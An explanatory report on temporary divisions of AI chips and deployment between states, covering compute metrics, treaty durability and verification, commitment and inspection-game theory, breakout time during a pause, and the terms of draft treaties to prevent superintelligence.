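# Provisional partitions of compute and AI deployment: can they be made durable and verifiable?

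## What counts as a provisional partition of compute or deployment

A provisional partition temporarily divides AI chips, or the use of AI systems, into zones with different rules. For example, a company might be allowed to train any model in one zone but only to run existing models in another. Whoever sets the partition intends to review or remove it later. Some partitions come from a single government's regulations and others from agreements between states, and several of the most detailed exist only as researchers' drafts.

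Most of these partitions are defined by hardware. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a group of independent scientists gives five reasons to verify AI through computing power, or "compute". Developers of the most capable models need large amounts of it. The machines fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. The supply also depends on few companies, and one of them, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

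### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most of the arithmetic in AI can run in parallel, so these chips far outperform ordinary processors at it, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains. Engineers mount several chips in a server, stack the servers in racks and join the racks with fast cables into a cluster. A data center is the building that houses one or more clusters with their power and cooling. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use "cluster" more loosely in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which matters when deciding where to divide compute. They count chips scattered over many sites as one large cluster if a single body controls them and together they have the power of thousands of high-end chips.

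Chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, hundreds of billions or more in large systems. Training builds or changes a model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the output improves. Inference runs a finished model, and the numbers stay fixed while the chips compute an answer to somebody's question.

Reinforcement learning blurs the difference between training and inference. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the model toward the high-scoring ones. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that this matters for American chip rules because inference, once treated as secondary, has become central to training. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest that data that models generate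 through inference may make up a growing part of training. A rule that allows inference and forbids training therefore has to address the large amount of inference that is part of training.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and TPP

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. People measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement can set its threshold as a total, like a limit on distance traveled, or as a rate, like a speed limit.

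Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second on paper by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. (An 8-bit operation uses eight binary digits for each number; fewer digits make arithmetic faster but less precise.) Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world total at more than 15 million.

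American export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls. TPP amounts to the chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or a little under 16,000.

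TPP does not measure how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, and inference depends heavily on that speed. The H20 has a far lower TPP than the H100, yet the Institute for Progress found it 20% faster at inference tasks. When the United States eased its policy on sales to China in January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) capped both TPP, at 21,000, and memory bandwidth.

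### Five ways to draw the line

A partition can separate places, users, kinds of computing, sizes of cluster or periods of time. One example of each:

- Place: rival states could run their most sensitive computations only in neutral data centers that they build and guard together, an option the UN board lists.
- User: a seller needs an American license to ship advanced chips to a company with headquarters in China even if the office that receives them is in another country, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.
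- Kind of computing: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running but prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Size: the same draft would prohibit anyone from gathering more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site.
- Time: Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a cap on training compute that would end after five years, with the option of a two-year extension.

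Deployment, the release of a model for people to use, can be divided in the same ways. A government could let only hospitals use a model. In an example from Baker and colleagues, states could agree to release powerful models widely only after tests show that the risks are manageable.

Each kind of partition has its own weakness. Under a geographical limit, a developer can rent capacity in another country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the race to superintelligence, points out in the *Summary* of its work on verification that most chips that run AI can also train it. An operator's claim that a data center does only inference therefore needs checking. A size limit gives developers a reason to spread one training run over many small sites. Finke notes that developers who expect a time limit to lapse can spend its last months preparing to speed up.

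Limits on cluster size and limits on total compute also depend on each other, because a small cluster can do the work of a larger one if it runs for longer. Sixteen H100s at full speed for a year perform almost exactly 10^24 operations, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. At half speed, which they assume when estimating costs, the same chips would take two years to reach that threshold and about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which the draft requires approval and monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards equal 33 H100s, so around 48 gaming cards would match the sixteen H100s. A lower limit would close some of this gap but would also cover more and more ordinary equipment, which is why Baker and colleagues confine their study to thousands of chips running for months.

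### Four properties that do not come as a package

A partition is provisional if its terms include a date or a condition for reviewing or ending it. It can end in stages. Finke distinguishes a condition that relaxes a limit, for example by raising a compute cap one step, from a condition that terminates the agreement.

A partition is reversible if the parties can undo it at a cost they know beforehand. Switching chips off is reversible in this sense, but crushing them is not.

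A partition is durable if it survives a change in the parties' interests or governments. An agreement's stated duration is a poor guide to this. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses, had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2002. The 1953 Korean armistice was meant to last only until a peace settlement, but it is still in force.

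A partition is verifiable if others can check whether a party is keeping to it. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, this means confirming that the computing a party declares is what the party claims, and that the party has no undeclared large-scale computing. Punishing violations is a separate task. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification, shows that a treaty can last while a party secretly violates it. It has unlimited duration and 189 parties, and no state has ever used its exit clause, but Finke recounts that Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation when he was president of Russia.

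The four properties can occur separately, as an invented example shows. Arden has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and Brenn has 600,000. Each agrees to reserve 40% of its chips for inference, which is 400,000 in Arden and 240,000 in Brenn. The table lists four treaties that set this same division, each with exactly one of the properties.

| Treaty | End or review date | Cost of returning the chips to training | Next change of government | Checks |
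| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional only | Ends after 24 months | Unknown: engineers have torn out the cables between servers, and estimates run from $1 billion to $20 billion | Arden's opposition wins in month 9 and quits | None |
| Reversible only | None | $500 a chip: $200 million for Arden, $120 million for Brenn | Arden's opposition wins in month 9 and quits | None |
| Durable only | None | Unknown, $1 billion to $20 billion | All large parties in both countries support it, and it outlasts three elections in each | None |
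| Verifiable only | None | Unknown, $1 billion to $20 billion | Arden's opposition wins in month 9 and quits | Inspectors re-run 1% of logged work every month |

The end date of the provisional treaty is worth little. Arden leaves 15 months early, and even if it had stayed, nobody could have told its government what a return to training would cost. Under the verifiable treaty, Brenn learns promptly and reliably that Arden has resumed training, which is useful but does not keep Arden in the treaty. The durable treaty is still in force after a decade, but Brenn has never been able to rule out that Arden is training on 50,000 of the 400,000 chips.

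The properties affect one another, and better checking can make a partition more durable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries during which compute keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly cheats can reach the level at which both were frozen, and the less time the other has to respond. In one worked example, the two can sustain cooperation until month 18.9. Verified safety research on both sides, or cheaper monitoring, extends this to month 31.8 at best, a gain of about 13 months.

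### Easy to accept, easy to abandon

The terms that persuade a government to sign a partition also tend to let it leave. In the reversible treaty above, undoing the deal costs $200 million, less than 2% of the roughly $12.5 billion that the 400,000 chips cost at 2025 prices. Arden's finance minister will like that figure, but it is also the technical cost of breaking the deal. If the negotiators raised it to $10 billion, by moving the chips abroad or dismantling the network between them, a new government in Arden would have a strong reason to stay. It would have the same reason to stay if the danger disappeared in the third year, and both countries would then be maintaining a partition that benefits neither of them.

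Finke sees the same tension in real treaty-making. Governments are likely to change their views on AI faster than on most other subjects, so they will probably want a plausible way out before they sign. If leaving is too difficult, a government will probably violate the agreement instead, which makes the agreement less durable than its strict terms suggest. But an agreement with no end condition may continue after the parties have dealt with the risks that motivated it.

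A fixed end date seems fair and is easy to check, but the limit lapses on that date whether or not AI has become safe to develop. The approaching deadline also gives everyone with money at stake an occasion to lobby for or against renewal. Ending the limit only after adequate progress in safety research, for example, would tie it to its purpose. But governments can disagree in good faith about whether such progress has happened, and companies that profit from the end of the limits have a strong incentive to make it look as though it has. According to Finke, conditions that track the real risk more closely are usually harder to check.

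Numerical limits also become looser as algorithms and training data improve. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years will be more capable than one trained with 10^24 FLOP today, and Scher and colleagues think it could be much more capable. Their draft lets the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. Without that power, a cap could survive every election in Arden and Brenn but no longer prevent what its drafters feared.

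## Why a temporary agreement holds or fails in theory

Two governments may be unable to keep a partition even when both gain from it and each knows exactly what the other wants. The usual reason is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have the motive and the means to break the bargain or demand new terms, and nobody can force it to keep its word. Most of the theory comes from the study of war and nuclear inspections, and Gan's model of an AI pause builds on it.

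### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, under broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason states still fight, he argues, is that power shifts over time. A state that expects to grow stronger can offer generous terms now, but it cannot credibly promise to keep offering them once its rival is too weak to object.

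Suppose that Arden and Brenn, the invented countries of the previous section, divide something worth 1 a year, and that each year counts 0.9 times as much as the year before. The whole stream is then worth 10. Brenn has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance next year, when Arden will have grown. War would cost Brenn 2. If Brenn fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it keeps the peace, Arden can give it at most 1 this year. From next year on, Arden needs to offer only what Brenn could get by fighting then, 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Peace brings Brenn at most 1.9, so it attacks. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 55%, peace could bring it 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, and it would have no reason to fight.

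Both countries in this example know the odds, and both would like to avoid the losses of war. Brenn fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" later, though it does not expect an attack. Fearon finds the same reasoning in Berlin in 1914. German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans once Russia was stronger. Fearon adds that this fear probably did not cause the war by itself, though it made Germany more willing to risk one.

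Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and struggles over policy within one country. In his general condition, bargaining breaks down when what the rising side could take by force grows, in one period, by more than peace would save. If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake and both sides are patient, a jump of more than 25 percentage points in the rising side's chance of winning is enough to cause a breakdown. A shift of the same size spread over many periods may not cause one, because the two sides can adjust the terms gradually.

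The terms of a compute partition can themselves produce such a jump. Suppose Arden can keep adding chips during a two-year freeze on training and Brenn cannot. When the freeze ends, Arden can ask for a much better deal, and Brenn may foresee this and refuse to sign. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

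Fearon's model also suggests that the rising state can gain by giving up part of the source of its new strength, since that removes its rival's reason to strike early. Arden could accept a ceiling on new chips as well as on training. But *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* points out that a state that expects to grow stronger is put at a disadvantage by terms that make leaving harder. Arden will therefore resist the terms that would reassure Brenn.

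### When cheating pays

Even when power is stable, each side has to believe that the other will not cheat in secret. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) begins with ticket inspections in Munich, where a passenger with no scruples buys a ticket if the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection exceeds the fare. Avenhaus then applies similar reasoning to a state under an arms control treaty.

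Let d be the chance that inspectors detect a violation in time, L the violator's loss from the response, and G its gain if nobody notices. Both L and G are measured against what the party would have if it complied. The agreement holds if

d × L > (1 − d) × G.

With G = 10 and L = 5, the condition is 5d > 10 − 10d, or 15d > 10, so d must exceed two thirds. In general, d must exceed G ÷ (G + L).

A heavier response makes up for weaker inspection. If L rises to 10, inspectors need to catch only half of all violations, and if it rises to 20, a third. If L falls to 1, they need to catch 91%. A larger gain requires better inspection. With L back at 5, the detection chance must be above 50% for a gain of 5, 80% for a gain of 20 and 95% for a gain of 100. Because only the ratio of G to L matters, halving G lowers the required detection chance as much as doubling L. This is one reason to limit hardware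 as well as inspect it, because a party that can hide only a few chips has less to gain from hiding them.

False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant party 30% of the time and each accusation lowers its payoff by 3, compliance is worth −0.9 instead of 0, and the required chance rises from 67% to 73%. Avenhaus also shows that if a party always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, so an inspector free to choose would stop inspecting, and cheating would become worthwhile again. The inspector can prevent this by committing in advance, publicly and credibly, to a fixed procedure. This reasoning suggests that an agreement is stronger if its text sets the frequency of inspections than if it leaves the frequency to the inspectors.

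The condition also assumes that the injured party can still respond. Fearon illustrates the opposite case with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not restrain them, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate. Similarly, if an AI breakout gave a country a permanent advantage, detecting it afterward would be useless, so d stands for the chance of detection *in time* for the other side to respond.

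### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to gain a decisive or dangerous advantage. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a 2001 paper on inspection theory, uses a related "critical time", the time within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to meet its purpose. The critical time is the breakout time minus the time a response takes. If a breakout takes twelve months and the other side needs two months to restart its own program, inspectors have ten months to find the violation.

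In Avenhaus's model, the gain from cheating grows with every day that it goes undetected. Inspectors check thoroughly at the end of each year and find any violation. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 10 a year and the penalty for discovery is 5. A cheat caught after six months breaks even. One who starts on 1 January and is caught at the end of the year has a net gain of 5, even though discovery was certain. Adding a perfectly reliable midyear inspection would reduce the net gain to zero, whether the cheating started in January or July. If that inspection sometimes missed violations, cheating from January would again bring a net gain on average.

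Negotiators can use breakout time as a design target. They estimate how long detection and response will take, then set the limits so that a breakout would take longer. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time of at least one year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a rough example for AI. Its training ceiling would take 16 H100s a year to reach at full speed, 64 H100s three months, and 1,000 H100s about six days. If detection and response together take three months, the verifier must be able to rule out hidden clusters of more than 64 H100s, a far stricter requirement than finding large data centers.

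Lowering the ceiling on the capability of permitted models can also meet the target, because a cheat then has further to go. However, breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for a nuclear bomb because AI models speed up AI research. A model halfway to a dangerous capability may help its developer cover the remaining distance faster, whereas half the enriched uranium for a weapon does not help to enrich the other half.

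### A pause that weakens while both sides keep it

Gan examined what happens to breakout time during a pause that both sides honor. Gan tested this on a proposal for a verified five-year pause by the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Both keep adding chips, and each country's compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles once a year. A follower that cheats advances through its own research and through diffusion, the ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It slows as the gap narrows, so the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped improving its AI, although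 it starts only six months behind.

If the follower complies for two years and only then begins to cheat, the gap in capability is the same as on the first day. But the follower now has sixteen times as much compute and four times the research capacity, so it catches up in 5.74 months. The response window has halved, though neither side has violated the agreement and a comparison of the two countries' models would show no change. In Gan's pause, the ability to break out grows while the visible gap stays fixed, whereas the growth of Powell's rising power is visible.

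Whether the pause lasts depends on the cost of monitoring and the value of cooperation. In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth a further 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. After subtracting development costs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that advances and 0.6 to the one that waits.

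These figures fit the detection condition above. A side that cheats undetected gains 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. If the other side finds out in time and restarts, both return to the race and the cheat loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The required chance of detection is therefore 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%, as Gan derives. It is low because both sides already gain a lot from restraint. At that rate, a breakout would still succeed about two times in three. That is enough risk to deter a government that compares expected values, but it would do little to reassure one that could not survive being wrong about the other side.

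The shorter the window, the faster monitors must produce findings to detect 32% of violations. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings, and neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The highest rate they will accept is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence needs a window of at least 6.89 months.

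| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter a breakout, but both governments would do better by racing than by paying the monitors. Powell describes a similar calculation in war, where a state attacks because defending the status quo indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

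A fixed detection standard has the same weakness. A requirement that inspectors find any violation within a year is adequate on the first day of Gan's pause. But if a violation begins at month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard even though the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it. Gan suggests a standard that tightens with time, an earlier restart date, or further safeguards.

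### Which assumptions carry the result

Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and varying them shows which ones matter. Each row of the table changes one thing from the baseline.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed AI progress takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
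| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, instead of 50% | 2.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and gets nothing from diffusion | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

In Gan's model, starting later helps a cheater only because more chips have accumulated, so a pause that also froze the number of chips would keep the window constant. This is a strong reason to limit chip production along with training, although that would also end the growth in computing for ordinary customers that makes a pause easier to accept. Outside the model, the window could still shrink if research on algorithms continued or leaked.

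The starting value of twelve months depends on diffusion, which supplies 81% of the follower's progress in the baseline. Nobody has measured that share. Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's judgments about how far behind the follower is and how long it would need to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader, six months behind and working alone, would need 4.4 months to catch up on the first day, which is too short for an agreement to start. Halving the monitoring cost would make an agreement possible, so whether near equals pause at all depends on that cost.

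Gan also keeps the leader's breakout window fixed at twelve months, although the leader's chips multiply too. If the leader's window shrinks with compute, and a twelve-month lead is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. The assumption about what makes a breakout decisive matters even more. Gan assumes that the leader loses as soon as the follower passes it during the pause. Yet in the same calibration, a leader that waited out the whole 36-month pause while the follower cheated would restart, regain the lead and reach the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. The clock therefore applies where a temporary lead can do lasting harm, for example through a cyberattack or a weapon. If only reaching the most advanced level first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

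The threat to restart is no more reliable. It deters cheating only if a government that discovers cheating would rather race than wait. In the baseline it would, with a payoff of 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting. But the baseline assumes lower catastrophe risks than Gan's own simulation, where racing from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating early on would rather keep waiting, and because the follower would know this, no amount of monitoring would deter it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible immediately, but restraint gains so little that the agreement is worthwhile only until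 month 0.1.

The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust than the 18.9-month date. In every variation that starts with a window, the window is shorter after two years. The date depends on national values, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the choice of those values. Even when all the conditions hold, both countries may still race, since neither gains by pausing alone. The game covers one decision at one review date and leaves out renewal, so it cannot be used to determine how long an agreement should run.

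### Fixed terms and the last round

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos argued that a limited term can make states more willing to sign an agreement. She assumes that nobody knows beforehand who will gain most from a new agreement, and that the parties learn this only by living under it. She also assumes that they dislike risk, that negotiating takes resources, and that breaking a promise brings a penalty. In the simplest version of her model, they choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements with a negotiation in between.

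In a hypothetical case, a treaty yields 10 in each period. The parties mean to share it equally, but one will get 8 and the other 2, and neither knows which it will be. Under a two-period treaty, each ends up with 16 or 4. If they sign for one period, see the result and reset the shares to 5 each, they end up with 13 or 7, less the cost of the second negotiation. A cautious government will often accept that cost. The shorter term also gives the party receiving 2 less reason to walk out halfway. More uncertainty about the agreement's effects therefore favors a fixed term. Koremenos concludes that noise, meaning other events that the parties may confuse with the agreement's effects, by contrast makes a fixed term less attractive. If they cannot tell whether the treaty or something else caused their losses, they would pay to renegotiate without knowing what to correct.

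Her main case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parties were unsure how it would affect their security, their industries and European integration, and they held review conferences every few years. Some of their fears proved groundless. The treaty required a decision on extending it, and Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* traces how making it permanent became the issue in the mid-1990s. The legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate may also influence how long they make agreements last, a factor to which *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* gives weight.

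In Koremenos's model, renegotiation reflects what the parties have learned but not changes in their bargaining power, so it does not solve Fearon's problem. If Arden has become much stronger during the first term, it can use the renewal talks to reopen the terms. The coffee agreements provide some evidence that fixed-term cooperation can survive a gradual shift in power. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos describes how Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas in 1962, while African producers with fast-growing harvests wanted flexibility. A limited term let both sides sign. Cooperation continued as successive agreements changed the quotas and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983. This roughly fits Powell's condition, since eight points over two decades is a slow shift, but AI capability can change much faster.

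An agreement can also collapse as the parties learn whom it favors, if their only remedy is to leave. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models a deal that either party can quit at any time and that favors one of them, though neither knows at first which. Disputes gradually reveal this, and a party that becomes convinced the deal works against it has a strong incentive to leave. A fixed term with renegotiation gives that party a reason to stay, because it can seek a better deal when the term ends.

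The counterargument is that a known end date weakens restraint as it approaches. The loss L in the detection condition often consists of future cooperation, which shrinks each month. Suppose a cheat would gain 10 and forfeit the rest of the agreement, worth 0.5 a month. With 24 months left, L is 12 and a detection chance of 45% is enough. With ten months left, L is 5 and the required chance is two thirds, as in the original example. With two months left, it is 91%. If both sides expect cheating in the final month, the prospect of cooperation in that month no longer deters cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first day. Game theorists call this backward induction.

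In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more than backward induction predicts. It predicts that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who know when the game will end will never cooperate, whatever the stakes. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the game's parameters significantly affected how much players cooperated at the start. Knowing that a round is the last still reduces cooperation. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens let players make separate choices for a round that was the last and for one that was not. Most cooperation was strategic, in that many players who would repay cooperation earlier in the game would not do so in the final round. Governments face larger stakes and have more ways to punish each other, so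 these results show a tendency but cannot predict how quickly a treaty would unravel.

An end date also limits what a cheater can gain. In Gan's 36-month pause, the follower at month 31.8 would need 4.2 months to catch up, which is all the time remaining. Any breakout that began later would be unfinished when the leader restarts on schedule. If the gain from cheating shrinks in proportion to the remaining months, as the loss from being caught does, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating does not rise. The danger near expiry comes from gains that do not shrink, such as a stock of hidden chips or a finished research plan that a developer can use the day after the limits lapse.

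The coffee producers had a reason to comply until the last day of each agreement because they expected to negotiate another one. AI rivals that agree to a pause have the same reason only if both expect a successor agreement, so there is reason to negotiate renewal well before the pause ends. In the example above, a government caught cheating with a year left forfeits 6. If it has already agreed to a further two years, it forfeits 18, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 63% to 36%.

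## How draft agreements set their terms, length and exit

Researchers have written full treaty texts for a compute partition, with deadlines, numbers and exit clauses. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has fifteen articles. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, has the same fifteen articles and much the same wording. Both aim to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

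The two drafts differ over who is in charge. Scher and colleagues propose a council of two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. They chose this design because they expect those two countries to matter most and a small council to adapt faster. The council in the website's draft has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most matters by majority.

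### Gathering the chips

Both drafts give governments 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a site that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building are therefore over the limit. Each government lists the location, type and serial numbers of its chips, updates the list at least every 90 days and announces any move 14 days ahead. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

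The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their property. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would stay where they are, with monitoring added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would send their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Concentrating the chips would also make them easier to disable if a government broke the treaty.

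Scher and colleagues expect authorities to reach clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100. Under the 120-day rule, a government still looking for a 40-chip cluster in month six would already be in breach. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the staged timetable into the treaty. Scher and colleagues consider this option but warn that stages also give a state more time to hide chips.

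### What sixteen chips can do

Both drafts ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require developers to report any run above 10^22 in advance. In the version by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. In the version from If Anyone Builds It, the run counts as approved after 30 days unless the agency rejects it or asks for more time.

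A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published many of them, so a treaty could not recall those models, but it could limit how far anyone modifies them.

How well these numbers work together depends on how much computing 16 unmonitored H100s can do. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so sixteen perform 1.58 × 10^16, or 7.9 × 10^15 at half speed. At the lower rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in 1.26 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching the ban at 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues estimate a week and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the same chips perform twice as fast.

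| Threshold | 16 H100s at half speed, 16-bit | The same chips, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP: approval and monitoring begin | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP: ban on further training of older models | 146 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP: ban on training new models | 4 years | 2 years |

Few developers would spend years on one run, so the limit on cluster size helps enforce the ban on new models fairly well, but it does much less to enforce the ban on modifying older ones. Somebody with 16 permitted chips could reach the ceiling for modifications in five months, or in ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic, at a site that no inspector visits.

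All three thresholds allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would match a run of about 8 × 10^25 today. Their draft therefore also restricts research on general training methods, more efficient chips and ways to train across scattered sites. Such training could also undermine the definition of a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at DeepMind trained models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines and got comparable performance.

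An agreement must therefore allow its training ceiling to fall as algorithms improve and to rise as AI becomes safer. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the ceiling whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computation than before. Under both treaty drafts, the head of the technical agency can change a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the two-member council, either China or the United States could let an emergency tightening lapse by withholding approval. In the fifteen-member council, which has a quorum of ten, six votes could be enough to keep the tightening or to raise the ceiling.

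### Three designs for ending the limits

The drafters disagree most about how a partition should end. They propose an unlimited term, a fixed term followed by conditions, or a ceiling that rises in steps.

| | Unlimited term | Five-year term | Ceiling that rises in steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How long it lasts | Until the parties amend it | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Until the ceiling is too high to restrict anyone |
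| Who decides to relax it | All parties; one objection blocks an amendment | The parties, on conditions that a new body proposes | Whoever certifies that a condition is met |
| If the parties disagree | The limits stay | The limits lapse | The ceiling stays where it is |
| Notice needed to leave | 12 months | 4 months | Set separately |
| What a departing state gives up | Its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips | Nothing | Set separately |

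The If Anyone Builds It draft, which has no end date, also sets the most demanding exit terms. Under *Article XV*, a state may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a common formula in arms control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over or permanently disable every cluster above the limit and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other states may sabotage or attack its facilities if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. Arden, the invented country with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, would give up chips worth about $31 billion at 2025 prices, as well as its factories.

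Scher and colleagues use almost the same exit clause, but their council would have to approve by consensus where a departing state's chips go. If the United States or China were leaving, it could therefore reject every proposed custodian. It would then have to disable the chips itself, and only sanctions or force could make it do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger measures negotiators could add, such as switches that let each side permanently shut off the other's clusters, or placing data centers in third countries, which could seize the chips.

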